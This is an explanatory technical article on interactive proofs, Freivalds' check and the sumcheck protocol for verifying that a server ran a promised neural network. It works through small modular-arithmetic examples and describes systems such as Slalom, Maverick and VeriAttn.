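# Interactive proofs and the sumcheck protocol for verifying neural network computation

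## What is being checked when a neural network's computation is verified?

An interactive proof is a protocol in which one party convinces another that a claim is true by answering random challenges. Theoretical computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985. Much later, others adapted it for clients who pay a server to run a large computation and want to know, without repeating the work, that the server did it correctly. Neural networks suit this approach unusually well because almost all of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing it. The main tool is the sumcheck protocol of Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, which lets a client check the sum of a very long list of values while doing only a little arithmetic.

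### The client, the server and the claim

A client sends an input x to a server, which holds a neural network and returns an output y. The network is a function f together with its weights W, a large table of numbers set by training. With a language model, x is a prompt and y is the reply.

The client usually cannot run f itself. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi et al., 2026), which presents a system for checking outsourced language models, reports that a laptop needs close to an hour to generate a 128-token reply (a token is a word or a piece of one) with Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model. So the client has no evidence of where the text it receives came from, and the server's operator has a reason to save money. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017), which presents an early system for proving neural network computations, calls a server "lazy" if it runs a simpler network than promised. The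 paper also considers a server taken over by malware, which might let the wrong people through a face-recognition check. For language models, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model of the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, or the right model with its weights stored in fewer bits (coarser quantization).

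Coarser quantization is very hard to detect from outside. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of full-precision models from that of their quantized copies, but accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance level. An operator can also send only some requests to the substitute model, or recognise benchmark questions and use the promised model for those. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports more success detecting a swap from 16-bit to 4-bit weights, although for the smaller models detection depended on which test prompts the auditor used.

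Substitution also seems to happen in practice. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints of "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to well-known models, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching some other model supports the suspicion of a swap but doesn't prove it.

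A valid proof of computation replaces this guesswork, but it shows only that y = f(W, x). If the network mistakes a handwritten 4 for a 9, an honest server can still prove that the network output 9, and Ghodsi and colleagues warn that their system cannot catch such errors. Likewise, a proof that a chatbot's answer came from a particular model is not evidence that the answer is true or that the model is good.

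Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system for open-weight language models, writes the full statement as y = F(W, x, r), where r is a random seed that the server did not choose. Without r in the statement, a server could try several seeds and send the reply it liked best. The input x has to include any hidden instructions that the operator puts before the user's words. F has to include the stopping rule, since otherwise any beginning of a correct reply would count as correct, and a server could cut a reply short and still prove it. A short public string identifies W, but who vouches for that string is a separate question.

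### Provers, verifiers and soundness

Cryptographers call the server the prover and the client the verifier. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023), a book-length survey of the field, defines an interactive proof by two properties.

- Completeness: if the prover is honest, the verifier accepts. In the protocols for neural networks this normally happens with certainty.
- Soundness: if the prover starts from a wrong y, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does afterwards. The number δ is the soundness error.

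The probability in the second property comes only from the verifier's random choices, so no choice of input or strategy can push it above δ. Thaler's definition allows δ to be as large as 1/3, but a verifier can reduce the error to δ^k by repeating the protocol k times and rejecting unless every run passes. Real systems are designed for a much lower error from the start. Ghodsi and colleagues keep it below 2^-30, about one in a billion, and Thaler mentions 2^-128 as a typical target where a single false acceptance would be catastrophic.

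This depends on the prover not knowing the challenges in advance. A prover that could predict them could prepare false answers to fit them, and the interaction would add nothing. The verifier therefore has to choose each challenge after receiving the message that the challenge tests.

The soundness bound in an interactive proof holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. An argument is weaker because its soundness relies on cryptography, so it holds only against provers with limited computing power. A prover that could break the cryptography could also "prove" false statements. But an argument can have properties that a plain interactive proof lacks, such as being checkable by anyone at any later time. Some proofs are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing beyond their own validity. Checking correctness doesn't require this, and SafetyNets and Sable both do without it,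 but an operator that wants to keep its weights secret needs a proof that hides them.

Verification also has to be efficient. Ghodsi and colleagues ask for a small proof, less work for the client than running the network itself, and not too much extra work for the server.

### From floating point to a finite field

The protocols do their arithmetic in a finite field, in the simplest case the integers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with every result reduced modulo p. Arithmetic in the field is exact, and the verifier can sample its elements uniformly at random. Because p is prime, a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, and the protocols' soundness depends on this bound. For example, 10x = 0 has ten solutions modulo 100 but only one, x = 0, modulo the prime 101.

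Neural networks normally compute in floating point, which rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. On a graphics processor, the order can depend on the software routine and on how many requests the server handles at once, so, as Solberg points out, floating-point inference is not strictly a function of its inputs. In a language model, a small rounding difference can change one token, which can change every token after it.

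The usual remedy is to first convert the network into an exact integer function. Ghodsi and colleagues multiply each weight and input by a scaling factor and round the result. With a factor of 16, a weight of 0.7 becomes 11.2, which rounds to 11. A modern language model also needs an exact rule for each rounding step and for functions such as the exponential. The proof is about the resulting integer model.

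These integers have to fit inside the field. The numbers 50 and 151 are the same element modulo 101, so a server that should have reported 50 could claim 151 and pass every check. Cryptographers call this wraparound. It is a constant danger for Solberg, who works with a prime of about 2^31, because a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29. Sable therefore comes with a bound for every intermediate quantity. Ghodsi and colleagues used much larger primes, 2^61 − 1 and 2^127 − 1, which is simpler but makes each operation slower.

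Conversion reduces accuracy, by an amount that varies widely. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of test text, Solberg's integer version of the model Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the 16-bit floating-point model at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. Merbaum and colleagues convert only the matrix products, and the client does the remaining steps in floating point. Perplexity changed by at most 0.2% for the models they tested.

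*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to avoid the integer model and to prove the floating-point computation used in ordinary serving, with a separate rounding rule for each operation. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its claim needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

### Turning a table into a polynomial

Suppose a network has one layer with weights W = [[1,2],[3,4]] and receives two inputs at once as the columns of Y = [[5,6],[7,8]]. The layer's output is the matrix product Z = WY = [[19,22],[43,50]], where the last entry is 3·6 + 4·8 = 50. Now suppose a cheating server reports 51 instead of 50.

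A client that recomputes one randomly chosen entry has a one in four chance of catching this server. With a million entries and only one wrong, the chance falls to one in a million. Polynomials let the client spread a single wrong entry over the whole object, so that almost any spot check will detect it.

By the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree at most d over a field F with |F| elements agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points. The total degree is the largest sum of exponents in any term. The bound holds because their difference is a nonzero polynomial, which in one variable has at most d roots, and induction extends the bound to several variables. A verifier can therefore check whether two polynomials are equal by comparing them at a random point, and two different polynomials pass this check with probability at most d/|F|.

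To use the lemma the client must first turn a table into a polynomial. Number the rows of W by r and the columns by c, each either 0 or 1. The multilinear extension of W is the unique polynomial of degree at most one in each variable that agrees with the table at all 0/1 points. For a two-by-two table one can write it down directly:

W̃(r, c) = (1 − r)(1 − c)·1 + (1 − r)c·2 + r(1 − c)·3 + rc·4

At r = 1, c = 0, three of the terms vanish and the formula returns 3, the right entry. But r can now be any field element. Modulo 101, at the row point r = 2:

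W̃(2, 0) = (−1)·1 + 2·3 = 5

W̃(2, 1) = (−1)·2 + 2·4 = 6

There is no row 2 in W, of course. The values 5 and 6 are a blend of the two real rows, minus one times the first plus twice the second. (It is a coincidence that they match the first row of Y.)

Thaler gives a short proof that the extension is unique. If two different such polynomials agreed on all the 0/1 points, their difference would have a term with the fewest variables. Setting that term's variables to 1 and all others to 0 makes every term vanish except this one. The difference is therefore nonzero at a 0/1 point, which contradicts the assumption that the polynomials agree there.

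Larger tables work the same way, with one variable for each bit of the row and column numbers. A matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns has about a million entries but needs only 20 variables, so the total degree is at most 20. Evaluating the extension at one point takes time proportional to the number of entries.

Extending the tables makes the cheating server's 51 easy to detect. The true and false tables agree in three of their four entries, but their extensions agree at very few points. Modulo 101, the true extension is Z̃(r, c) = 19 + 24r + 3c + 4rc, and the false table's extension is the same polynomial plus rc. The two agree only where r or c is zero, which is 201 of the 10,201 points, or just under 2%. This is almost exactly the lemma's bound of 2/101. At the point (2, 3), for instance, the true value is 100 and the false one is 106, which is 5 modulo 101. With p = 2^61 − 1 in place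 of 101, the chance of missing the lie falls below one in 10^18.

The client doesn't have the true Z to compare with, since it wanted to avoid computing Z. The method still works because the client can use W and Y to check the value of the true extension at one random point, with much less computation than the full product requires.

At the end of such a check, the verifier usually needs the value of W̃ at a random point. Computing it directly requires reading every weight, which is slow for a large model and impossible if the weights are secret. A polynomial commitment lets the verifier avoid this. It is a short string that fixes a polynomial, so the prover can later state the polynomial's value at any point and prove that the value is right. These commitments rely on cryptography, so a protocol that uses one is an argument.

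### How much of the arithmetic is matrix products

Solberg gives the dimensions of Qwen2.5-32B, from which we can count its multiplications. Each token passes through 64 layers as a list of 5,120 numbers. In each layer, the attention step lets a token draw on earlier ones, and its weight matrices take about 63 million multiplications per token. The three matrices of the feed-forward step that follows, each 5,120 by 27,648, take about 425 million. Attention also compares the token with every earlier token, at 10,240 multiplications each, so a token with 2,048 others before it adds about 21 million. These comparisons are also matrix products, but both matrices are computed during the run instead of one being fixed weights.

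The remaining operations work on one number at a time: normalisation, the activation function, some element-wise products and additions, and the exponentials inside softmax, which turns scores into proportions. For the same token in the same layer, they take roughly 180,000 steps. Even with the extra rounding that an integer model needs, they make up less than 0.1% of the total.

The small remainder accounts for more of the work of proving than its share of the computation suggests. A matrix product consists of additions and multiplications, so it is already a polynomial and the protocols can handle it directly. Rounding and activation functions are not low-degree polynomials, so provers commonly show that each value appears in a fixed table. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, Solberg counts about 7 × 10^11 of these table lookups, compared with roughly 6 × 10^14 multiplications in the matrix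 products.

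## How can a client check a matrix product without redoing it?

The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test for matrix products in 1977, before interactive proofs were introduced. The client needs only a random vector and a few matrix-vector multiplications.

### Freivalds' check

Suppose the client has two n-by-n matrices W and Y, and the server claims that their product is Z.

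1. The server sends Z.
2. The client draws a vector r of n field elements, each uniformly at random.
3. The client computes Zr. Separately, it computes Yr and multiplies the result by W, which gives W(Yr).
4. The client accepts if the two vectors are equal and rejects otherwise.

If Z is right, the vectors always match, because W(Yr) = (WY)r. Computing Yr first saves work because the client only multiplies matrices by vectors.

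In the running example, modulo 101, if the client draws r = (1, 10), then Yr = (65, 87), and multiplying by W gives (239, 543), which reduces to (37, 38). Multiplying the true Z by r gives the same result. The cheating server's Z, with 51 in place of 50, gives 43 + 510 = 553 in the second entry, which reduces to 48, so the client rejects. Because only the last entry of the false Z is wrong, and it is off by 1, the two results differ by r₂ in the second entry. The client therefore accepts the false Z only if r₂ = 0, which happens with probability 1/101.

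Similar reasoning covers every wrong answer. Let E = Z − WY. If Z is wrong, E has a nonzero entry e_j in some row e. The client accepts only if Er = 0, which requires e₁r₁ + … + eₙrₙ = 0. Given the other entries of r, exactly one value of r_j makes this sum zero, and the client draws it with probability 1/p. The soundness error is therefore at most 1/p, whatever Z the server chose, and k independent runs reduce this bound to 1/p^k. Freivalds' original version used vectors of zeros and ones, which can miss a wrong product half the time.

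The proof assumes that E doesn't depend on r. For this reason, *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), which includes the check as an optional subroutine, has the verifier freeze the claimed product before deriving any random vector.

The check takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method. At n = 4,096, that is about 50 million compared with 69 billion. The best known multiplication algorithm needs about n^2.37 operations, according to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025). The survey's version of the check uses less randomness because the client draws a single field element r and uses its powers (r, r², …, rⁿ) as the vector. A wrong row then passes only if r is a root of a polynomial of degree at most n, so the error bound rises from 1/p to n/p.

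### Checking one vector at a time

A language model generates one token at a time, so the server usually multiplies W by a single vector y. Merbaum and colleagues point out that combining the rows of W with a random vector takes as much work as computing Wy directly, so the basic check saves nothing in this case.

But the weights stay the same between requests. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses this to do the slow part once, in advance. The client draws r, computes s = rᵀW, which is a weighted sum of the rows of W, and stores r and s. For each later claim z = Wy, it compares rᵀz with s·y. If z is correct, the two are equal because rᵀ(Wy) = (rᵀW)y. A wrong z passes with probability at most 1/p.

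With r = (1, 10), the client gets s = (31, 42). For y = (6, 8), the second column of Y, s·y is 522, or 17 modulo 101. The dot product of r with the correct output (22, 50) is also 522, while its dot product with the false output (22, 51) is 532, or 27 modulo 101.

Each check now takes one multiplication per input value and one per output value. The feed-forward matrices in Qwen2.5-32B are 5,120 by 27,648, so checking a product with one of them takes 32,768 multiplications instead of 142 million. The client can also delete W after the preparation.

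Because the client now draws r before it sees any output, r has to stay secret. A server that knew r = (1, 10) could subtract 10 from the first entry and add 1 to the second, sending (12, 51) instead of (22, 50). The wrong output would pass the check, since 12 + 510 is also 522. Any error δ with rᵀδ = 0 passes in the same way, and anyone who knows r can easily find such errors.

A server that doesn't know r can learn about it by sending wrong answers and watching whether the client rejects them. Correct answers always pass, so they reveal nothing about r. The server learns from each rejection that rᵀδ is not zero for the error δ it tried, which rules out about 1/p of the possible vectors r. In the small example, the server could try the errors (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−2, 1) and so on. The eleventh attempt, (−10, 1), would pass, and from then on the server could add any multiple of that error to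 any output of this matrix without being caught.

The chance that at least one of q attempts succeeds is at most q/p. Tramèr and Boneh rely on the same bound when they reuse one secret vector across many layers and inputs. With a prime near 2^31, a server would need about a billion failed attempts to have a good chance of succeeding, and a sensible client stops or draws a new r after the first failure.

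### Slalom: an enclave checks a graphics processor

The verifier in Slalom is an enclave, a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. An enclave can sign a statement identifying the code it is running, so a remote user who trusts the manufacturer can trust the result. But enclaves were slow. Tramèr and Boneh used Intel's SGX, which had 128 MB of protected memory and gained almost nothing from running several threads. It classified 16 images a second with MobileNet, a small image network, while an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) classified 900.

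Slalom splits the network between the enclave and the untrusted GPU beside it. The user sends an image to the enclave, which passes each linear layer's input to the GPU. The GPU returns the output, and the enclave runs Freivalds' check on it, applies the activation function, and goes on to the next layer. The same check covers convolutions, in which a small filter slides across an image, because they are also linear. The non-linear steps that stay in the enclave were about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an older and much larger image network.

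Tramèr and Boneh converted the network to integers with a scaling factor of 2^8 and worked modulo 2^24 − 3, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The enclave ran each check twice, with random entries between −2^19 and 2^19, small enough for the products to fit exactly into double-precision numbers, which the processor handles quickly. A wrong result had a 2^-40 chance of passing the check at each layer, so a GPU cheating on a 50-layer network had less than a one in 22 billion chance of going undetected.

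They then compared the system's throughput, in images per second, with that of running everything inside the enclave. VGG16 sped up the most, by up to 20.3 times. Its weights didn't fit into protected memory, and the precomputed vectors cut the enclave's storage from 550 MB to 36 MB. MobileNet sped up only 3.6 times, since its designers had already reduced the arithmetic per layer and the check needs at least one multiplication per input and output value. A MobileNet variant without the activation between paired convolutions sped up 6.4 times, and ResNets, a family of deeper networks, had speedups of 6.6 to 14.4 times.

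These gains are relative to a slow baseline. The unprotected GPU had over 50 times the enclave's throughput, so Slalom was still much slower than the GPU alone. The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time. The enclave and the GPU also exchanged over 50 MB for each VGG16 image, which is practical only inside one machine. The guarantee to the remote user depends on the enclave hardware, and researchers had already published attacks on SGX by then. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem, partly because the weights change at every step and the client can't reuse s.

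### Language models make the split harder

Slalom's division of labour worked because the non-linear steps of image networks needed little computation. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when it is applied to a language model. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so a 6,000-token prompt produces a table of 36 million scores for each attention head (one of several parallel copies of the attention step). The GPU has to send that table to the enclave, which must compute softmax over all of it, with an exponential for each entry, and send the result back for the next product.

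VeriAttn leaves the exponentials on the GPU too and has the enclave verify them. It uses a newer kind of enclave, Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine and much more memory. On models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with 6,000-token prompts, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than a Slalom-style split. With 10,000-token outputs, it generated tokens 3.9 to 5.4 times faster.

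### Maverick: a laptop checks a data centre

Merbaum and colleagues don't use the enclave. In the verification-only mode of their system, Maverick, the client is an ordinary laptop or desktop and the server is a remote GPU running a model with public weights. The server receives the prompt, runs the whole model and streams back the generated tokens and the output of every multiplication by a weight matrix. For Qwen3-32B, that is 257 matrix outputs per token.

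The client replays everything in between: normalisation, activation functions and the whole attention computation. Starting from the prompt, this replay gives it the input of the first matrix product. It takes the output from the server's stream, computes the input of the next product from it, and continues to the end. It then checks all the claimed products and confirms that each token was the one to which the model gave the highest score. (With a seed agreed in advance, the client can also check a randomly sampled token.)

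The replay has to match the server's arithmetic bit for bit, even on different hardware. Merbaum and colleagues therefore built every non-linear step from the five operations that the floating-point standard requires to round identically on all hardware: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root. They also fixed the order of operations and avoided library functions such as the usual exponential.

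For a prompt with many tokens, the client combines the claims into one per matrix. It multiplies each token's input and output by the same secret random number, then sums the inputs and outputs separately. These sums are Yr and Zr from Freivalds' original check, where the columns of Y and Z are the tokens' inputs and outputs. The client then uses its precomputed vectors to test whether W(Yr) equals Zr.

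Beyond running inference, the server only has to send data. With Qwen3-32B, the laptop received about 8 tokens a second, more than 200 times its local generation speed. It verified each token in 8.5 milliseconds but took 0.12 seconds to receive the token's 13.8 MB of intermediate results over a 1 Gb/s connection. A desktop with a 16 GB GPU held some of the matrices itself, which halved the traffic and raised the speed to 18 tokens a second. With Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model that neither machine could run, the laptop received 7 to 15 tokens a second and the desktop 24 to 33. Llama 4 activates only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so the server has less to send.

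In these experiments the client reused its secret vectors for all requests, as in Slalom. This keeps storage low, at 1.65 GB for Qwen3-32B, most of which is the table that turns tokens into vectors. To replace the secret vectors, the client must combine the rows of every weight matrix again, which took more than 7 seconds on the desktop because it had to read 32 GB of weights from disk.

Merbaum and colleagues' main theoretical contribution is a way to do this with less computation. They first encode the columns of W with an error-correcting code, which turns any nonzero error into one that affects a large fraction of a longer vector. The client can then use a random vector with only a few nonzero entries, which is quick to apply because the client reads only the corresponding rows of the encoded matrix. Without the encoding, such a vector would usually miss an error in a single output entry.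 If the affected fraction is δ, a random vector with t nonzero entries misses the error with probability at most (1 − δ)^t + 1/(p − 1). With δ = 1/2, t = 31 and their 31-bit prime p, this is about one in a billion, and they run the check twice. Anyone can recompute the encoded matrices from the public weights, so the preparation involves no secret.

With this method a refresh took about 1.5 seconds, but the encoded matrices for Qwen3-32B occupy 256 GB of disk. A client therefore has to choose between fresh randomness for every request and low storage use. Either way, it has to process the genuine weights once or trust someone who did. The bound holds against a server with unlimited computing power, as long as the client's random choices stay hidden until the server has answered.

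Maverick can also hide the prompt from the server, but then every matrix product needs its own round trip. Merbaum and colleagues recommend that mode only for machines with a very fast link, such as GPUs in the same data centre.

### Attempts to test floating-point products

All of these bounds assume exact arithmetic. In floating point, the two sides of the check differ slightly even for an honestly computed product, so the client has to accept any difference below some tolerance. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) replaces the 0/1 vectors with normally distributed ones and analyses the effect of rounding. It is meant to catch computational faults, which, unlike a dishonest server, don't adapt to the test.

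Papers disagree on how to set the tolerance. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), a proposal for trustworthy hardware benchmarks, measures the typical rounding difference on a given device and sets the limit at three times that value. In one test, the check caught a corrupted product because the difference was 2.0 × 10^-3, above the limit of 6.1 × 10^-4. In *Kernel Contracts*, a proposal for specifying what GPU routines must compute, Veit (2026) calls a tolerance circular if it is copied from the measured error of the implementation under test. Veit would derive it from the number format and how much error the application can accept.

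Veit's objection matters more when the device belongs to the server being checked, since a server that influences the calibration can loosen its own test. Even a well-chosen tolerance lets the server add a small error of its choice to every product, and the 1/p bound doesn't limit the effect of those errors after 64 layers. Maverick avoids the problem because it checks exact integer products. VeriAttn does verify floating-point products and exponentials.

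### What the client still has to receive and redo

To use Freivalds' check, the client must already have the product, so it first has to download the intermediate results. At 13.8 MB per token, a 1,024-token prompt on Qwen3-32B produces about 14 GB of them. Downloading that much over Maverick's 1 Gb/s connection would take nearly two minutes before the laptop could show the first word. A home or mobile connection would take much longer.

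The client also has to redo every step that isn't a product with fixed weights, including attention, which takes more computation as the conversation gets longer. By the previous section's counts for Qwen2.5-32B, comparing a token with 2,048 earlier ones takes about 4% of the layer's multiplications, and comparing it with 16,384 takes about a quarter. For Maverick, the laptop's own computation became the bottleneck for prompts of 2,048 tokens or more.

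The client also needs either the weights or a vector s computed from them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a commitment to secret weights isn't enough, because an auditor can't combine rows that it can't read. An operator with a private model would also need to prove that s is right. For this reason, some systems run Freivalds' check inside a general-purpose SNARK, which requires much more computation from the server.

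The most basic of these limits is the traffic, since the client can't multiply Z by r without having Z. The sumcheck protocol removes this limit by having the server prove a claim about the value of Z̃, the multilinear extension of Z, at a single random point, so the client doesn't need to see all of Z.

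## How does the sumcheck protocol prove a matrix product or a convolution?

The value of Z̃ at a random point is a long sum of products of entries from W and Y. The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, checks such a sum one variable at a time.

### The protocol, round by round

Let g be a polynomial in v variables over the field, with degree at most d in each variable. The prover claims that the values of g at all 2^v points with 0/1 coordinates add up to C. With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms. The verifier evaluates g only once, at a random point, at the end.

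1. The prover sends a polynomial s₁(t) in a single variable. It claims that s₁(t) is the sum of g(t, x₂, …, x_v) over all 0/1 values of x₂ to x_v.
2. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = C, since the terms with x₁ = 0 and the terms with x₁ = 1 together make up the whole sum. It also checks that s₁ has degree at most d.
3. The verifier draws a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that the sum of g(r₁, x₂, …, x_v) equals s₁(r₁). This sum has half as many terms.
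4. They do the same for each remaining variable. In round i the verifier checks that sᵢ(0) + sᵢ(1) equals the value left over from the round before, then draws rᵢ.
5. After v rounds there is nothing left to add. The verifier evaluates g at (r₁, …, r_v) and accepts if the result equals s_v(r_v).

Suppose a prover claims that the dot product of (2, 0, 1, 3) and (4, 1, 5, 2) is 19, working modulo 101 as before. Two bits index the four positions, so each list has a multilinear extension in two variables. The polynomial g is the product of the two extensions and has degree 2 in each variable. In the first round, an honest prover sends s₁(t) = 8 + t + 2t². The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 8 + 11 = 19, then draws the challenge 5, so the new claim is s₁(5) = 63. In the second round, the prover sends s₂(t) = −27 + 171t − 54t². The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = −27 + 90 = 63, then draws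 the challenge 2, so the final claim is s₂(2) = 99. At the point (5, 2), the extensions of the two lists equal 33 and 3, and 33 · 3 = 99, so the verifier accepts.

This saves nothing with four terms, but with a billion terms the prover sends 30 polynomials of degree 2, or 90 field elements. The prover can leave out a third of these elements because the verifier can compute sᵢ(0) by subtracting sᵢ(1) from the current claim (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026, *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving*).

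### Why a false claim fails

Suppose C is wrong. The honest polynomial s₁ adds up to the true total, so a prover that sends it fails the first check. To pass, it has to send a different polynomial s₁*, also of degree at most d. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d field elements, so s₁ and s₁* agree at the random point r₁ with probability at most d/p.

If the prover's false polynomial agrees with the true one at the verifier's random point, the new claim is true and the prover can answer honestly from there on. Otherwise the new claim is also false, with one fewer variable. If the claim is still false after the last round, the verifier always rejects it, because it evaluates g itself. The prover has v chances of such an agreement, each with probability at most d/p, so the soundness error is at most vd/p. For 30 variables, degree 2 and p = 2^61 − 1, that is about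 one in 4 × 10^16.

Without the degree check in step 2, a prover working modulo 101 could send a polynomial of degree 100 that matches the honest s₁ at every point except 0, where it takes whatever value the prover needs. The prover would then survive the round with probability 100/101. In practice the prover sends the values at 0, 1, …, d, and d + 1 values can't describe a polynomial of degree higher than d.

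### Thaler's identity for matrix products

For Z = WY, where all the matrices are n by n, Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, proved the identity

Z̃(q, r) = Σⱼ W̃(q, j) · Ỹ(j, r)

Here j runs over the n column numbers of W, written in binary, and q and r are any points with log n coordinates each (logarithms are to base 2). When q and r are 0/1 points, this is the usual rule for one entry of a matrix product. Both sides have degree at most one in each coordinate of q and r. Only one such polynomial agrees with Z at all 0/1 points, so the two sides are equal everywhere.

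The identity reduces the matrix product to one dot product of length n. The values W̃(q, j) are a weighted sum of the rows of W, and the values Ỹ(j, r) are a weighted sum of the columns of Y, with weights that depend on q and r respectively. For n = 4,096 the sum has 12 variables, while a sum over every multiplication in the product would have 36.

To check a product, the verifier draws q and r at random after receiving Z, and computes Z̃(q, r). The two parties then run sumcheck on the identity. By the end, a random point s has replaced j, and the verifier evaluates W̃(q, s) and Ỹ(s, r) and multiplies them.

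In the running example, with W = [[1,2],[3,4]] and Y = [[5,6],[7,8]], the verifier draws q = 2 and r = 3, and the true Z gives the claim 100. At q = 2 the rows of W blend into (5, 6), so W̃(2, t) = 5 + t. At r = 3 the columns of Y blend into (8, 10), so Ỹ(t, 3) = 8 + 2t. There is one variable and therefore one round:

- The prover sends (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t².
- The verifier adds the values at 0 and 1, which are 40 and 60, and gets 100.
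- It draws the challenge 4. The polynomial's value there is 144, or 43 modulo 101.
- It computes W̃(2, 4) = 9 and Ỹ(4, 3) = 16. Their product is also 144, so it accepts.

The cheating server's false Z changes the claimed sum from 100 to 5, so the honest polynomial, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to the true sum, would fail the first check. The server's best option is a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5 and that agrees with the honest one at as many points as possible, such as 22 + 51t + 11t². Its values at 0 and 1 are 22 and 84, which sum to 106, or 5 modulo 101, so it passes the first check. It agrees with the honest polynomial only at t = 10 and t = 20. At the challenge t = 4 its value is 99, but the verifier computes 43 and rejects. Two different quadratics agree on at most two points, so the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 2/101.

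The verifier could also have failed earlier, by drawing a point (q, r) where the extensions of the false and true tables are equal. That happens with probability at most 2 log n/p, and the sumcheck adds at most another 2 log n/p. For n = 4,096 and p = 2^61 − 1, these bounds total about 2 in 10^17.

### How the prover folds its tables

The prover halves its table of N entries in each round by folding, so it doesn't have to pass over the full table log N times. When a challenge r arrives, the prover pairs each entry in the first half of the table with the matching entry in the second half and replaces the pair with (1 − r) times the first entry plus r times the second. This takes one multiplication per pair.

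In the dot-product example, folding with the challenge 5 turns (2, 0, 1, 3) into (−3, 15) and (4, 1, 5, 2) into (9, 6). The dot product of the two shorter lists is −27 + 90 = 63, which is the claim for the second round. Folding them again with the challenge 2 gives 33 and 3, the two values in the final check.

The prover computes each message from the current tables. For s₁(0) it takes the dot product of their first halves, 2·4 + 0·1 = 8, and for s₁(1) the dot product of their second halves, 1·5 + 3·2 = 11. For s₁(2) it first extends the line through each pair of corresponding entries in the two halves one step further. Because the tables halve every round, all the rounds together take less than twice as much work as the first.

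For a matrix product, the prover folds W by rows until one blended row of n numbers is left, and folds Y by columns in the same way. Each fold takes just under n² multiplications. The sumcheck on the two lists of length n then adds only a few multiplications per entry. At n = 4,096 the total is about 34 million field multiplications, or 0.05% of the 69 billion in the schoolbook product. The prover can compute Z by any method, including the fastest known ones, because the proof uses only W, Y and the finished result. It can also write the folded tables over its copies of the matrices, so it needs almost no extra memory.

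Thaler implemented this over the field with 2^61 − 1 elements. For two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, a plain program took 2.17 seconds to compute the product in ordinary 64-bit integers, and the proof took another 0.03 seconds. At 2,048 by 2,048, the times were 18.23 and 0.13 seconds. The comparison somewhat favours the protocol, because the baseline was a naive sequential multiplication and an optimised library is many times faster. The verifier's saving was also modest at these sizes. It took 0.67 seconds for the smaller product and 2.89 for the larger, mostly to evaluate the extensions in a single pass with very little memory. But the verifier's work grows roughly with n² and the product's with n³, so the saving increases with matrix size.

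In the same paper, a prover that treated a 512 by 512 matrix product as a circuit of separate additions and multiplications took 22.98 seconds, even with a shortcut for the additions. Evaluating the circuit took 6.07 seconds. For an n by n product, that prover also had to store on the order of n³ intermediate values, and Thaler expected memory to limit such provers long before running time did.

The overhead is small only when Y has many columns. For an m-by-n matrix W and a Y with b columns, Ghodsi and colleagues put the prover's extra work at about n(m + b), while the product takes mnb multiplications. With a single column, the proof takes about as much work as the product. Freivalds' check had the same problem with one token at a time, but here the server can avoid it by generating the whole reply first, collecting the inputs of each weight matrix as the columns of one Y, and proving them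 together. For the 5,120 by 27,648 matrices in Qwen2.5-32B, blending the weights takes about 142 million multiplications regardless of the number of tokens. With 1,024 tokens, that is about 0.1% of the multiplications in the product.

### Compared with Freivalds' check

Thaler's identity is closely related to Freivalds' check. Combining the columns of Y multiplies Y on the right by a vector, here (−2, 3), and combining the rows of W multiplies W on the left by (−1, 2). The prover therefore claims a value for aᵀWYb, where a and b are random vectors, each determined by log n field elements. The prover then uses sumcheck to prove the dot product of aᵀW and Yb, which the verifier would otherwise have to compute itself.

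The main advantage of sumcheck over Freivalds' check is that the verifier can receive less data. Under either method, the verifier needs all of Z if Z is the final answer, but with sumcheck it needs only a claim about Z̃(q, r) if Z is an intermediate result. The rest of the proof for a 4,096 by 4,096 product is then 36 field elements from the prover and 12 challenges from the verifier. Thaler gives the example of raising an n by n matrix to the power 2^k by squaring it k times. Freivalds' check needs every intermediate matrix, or kn² field elements, while the sumcheck version needs n² for the final answer and on the order of k log n for everything else. In his other example, finding the longest of the shortest paths in a graph with a million nodes, sumcheck reduces the communication from terabytes to kilobytes.

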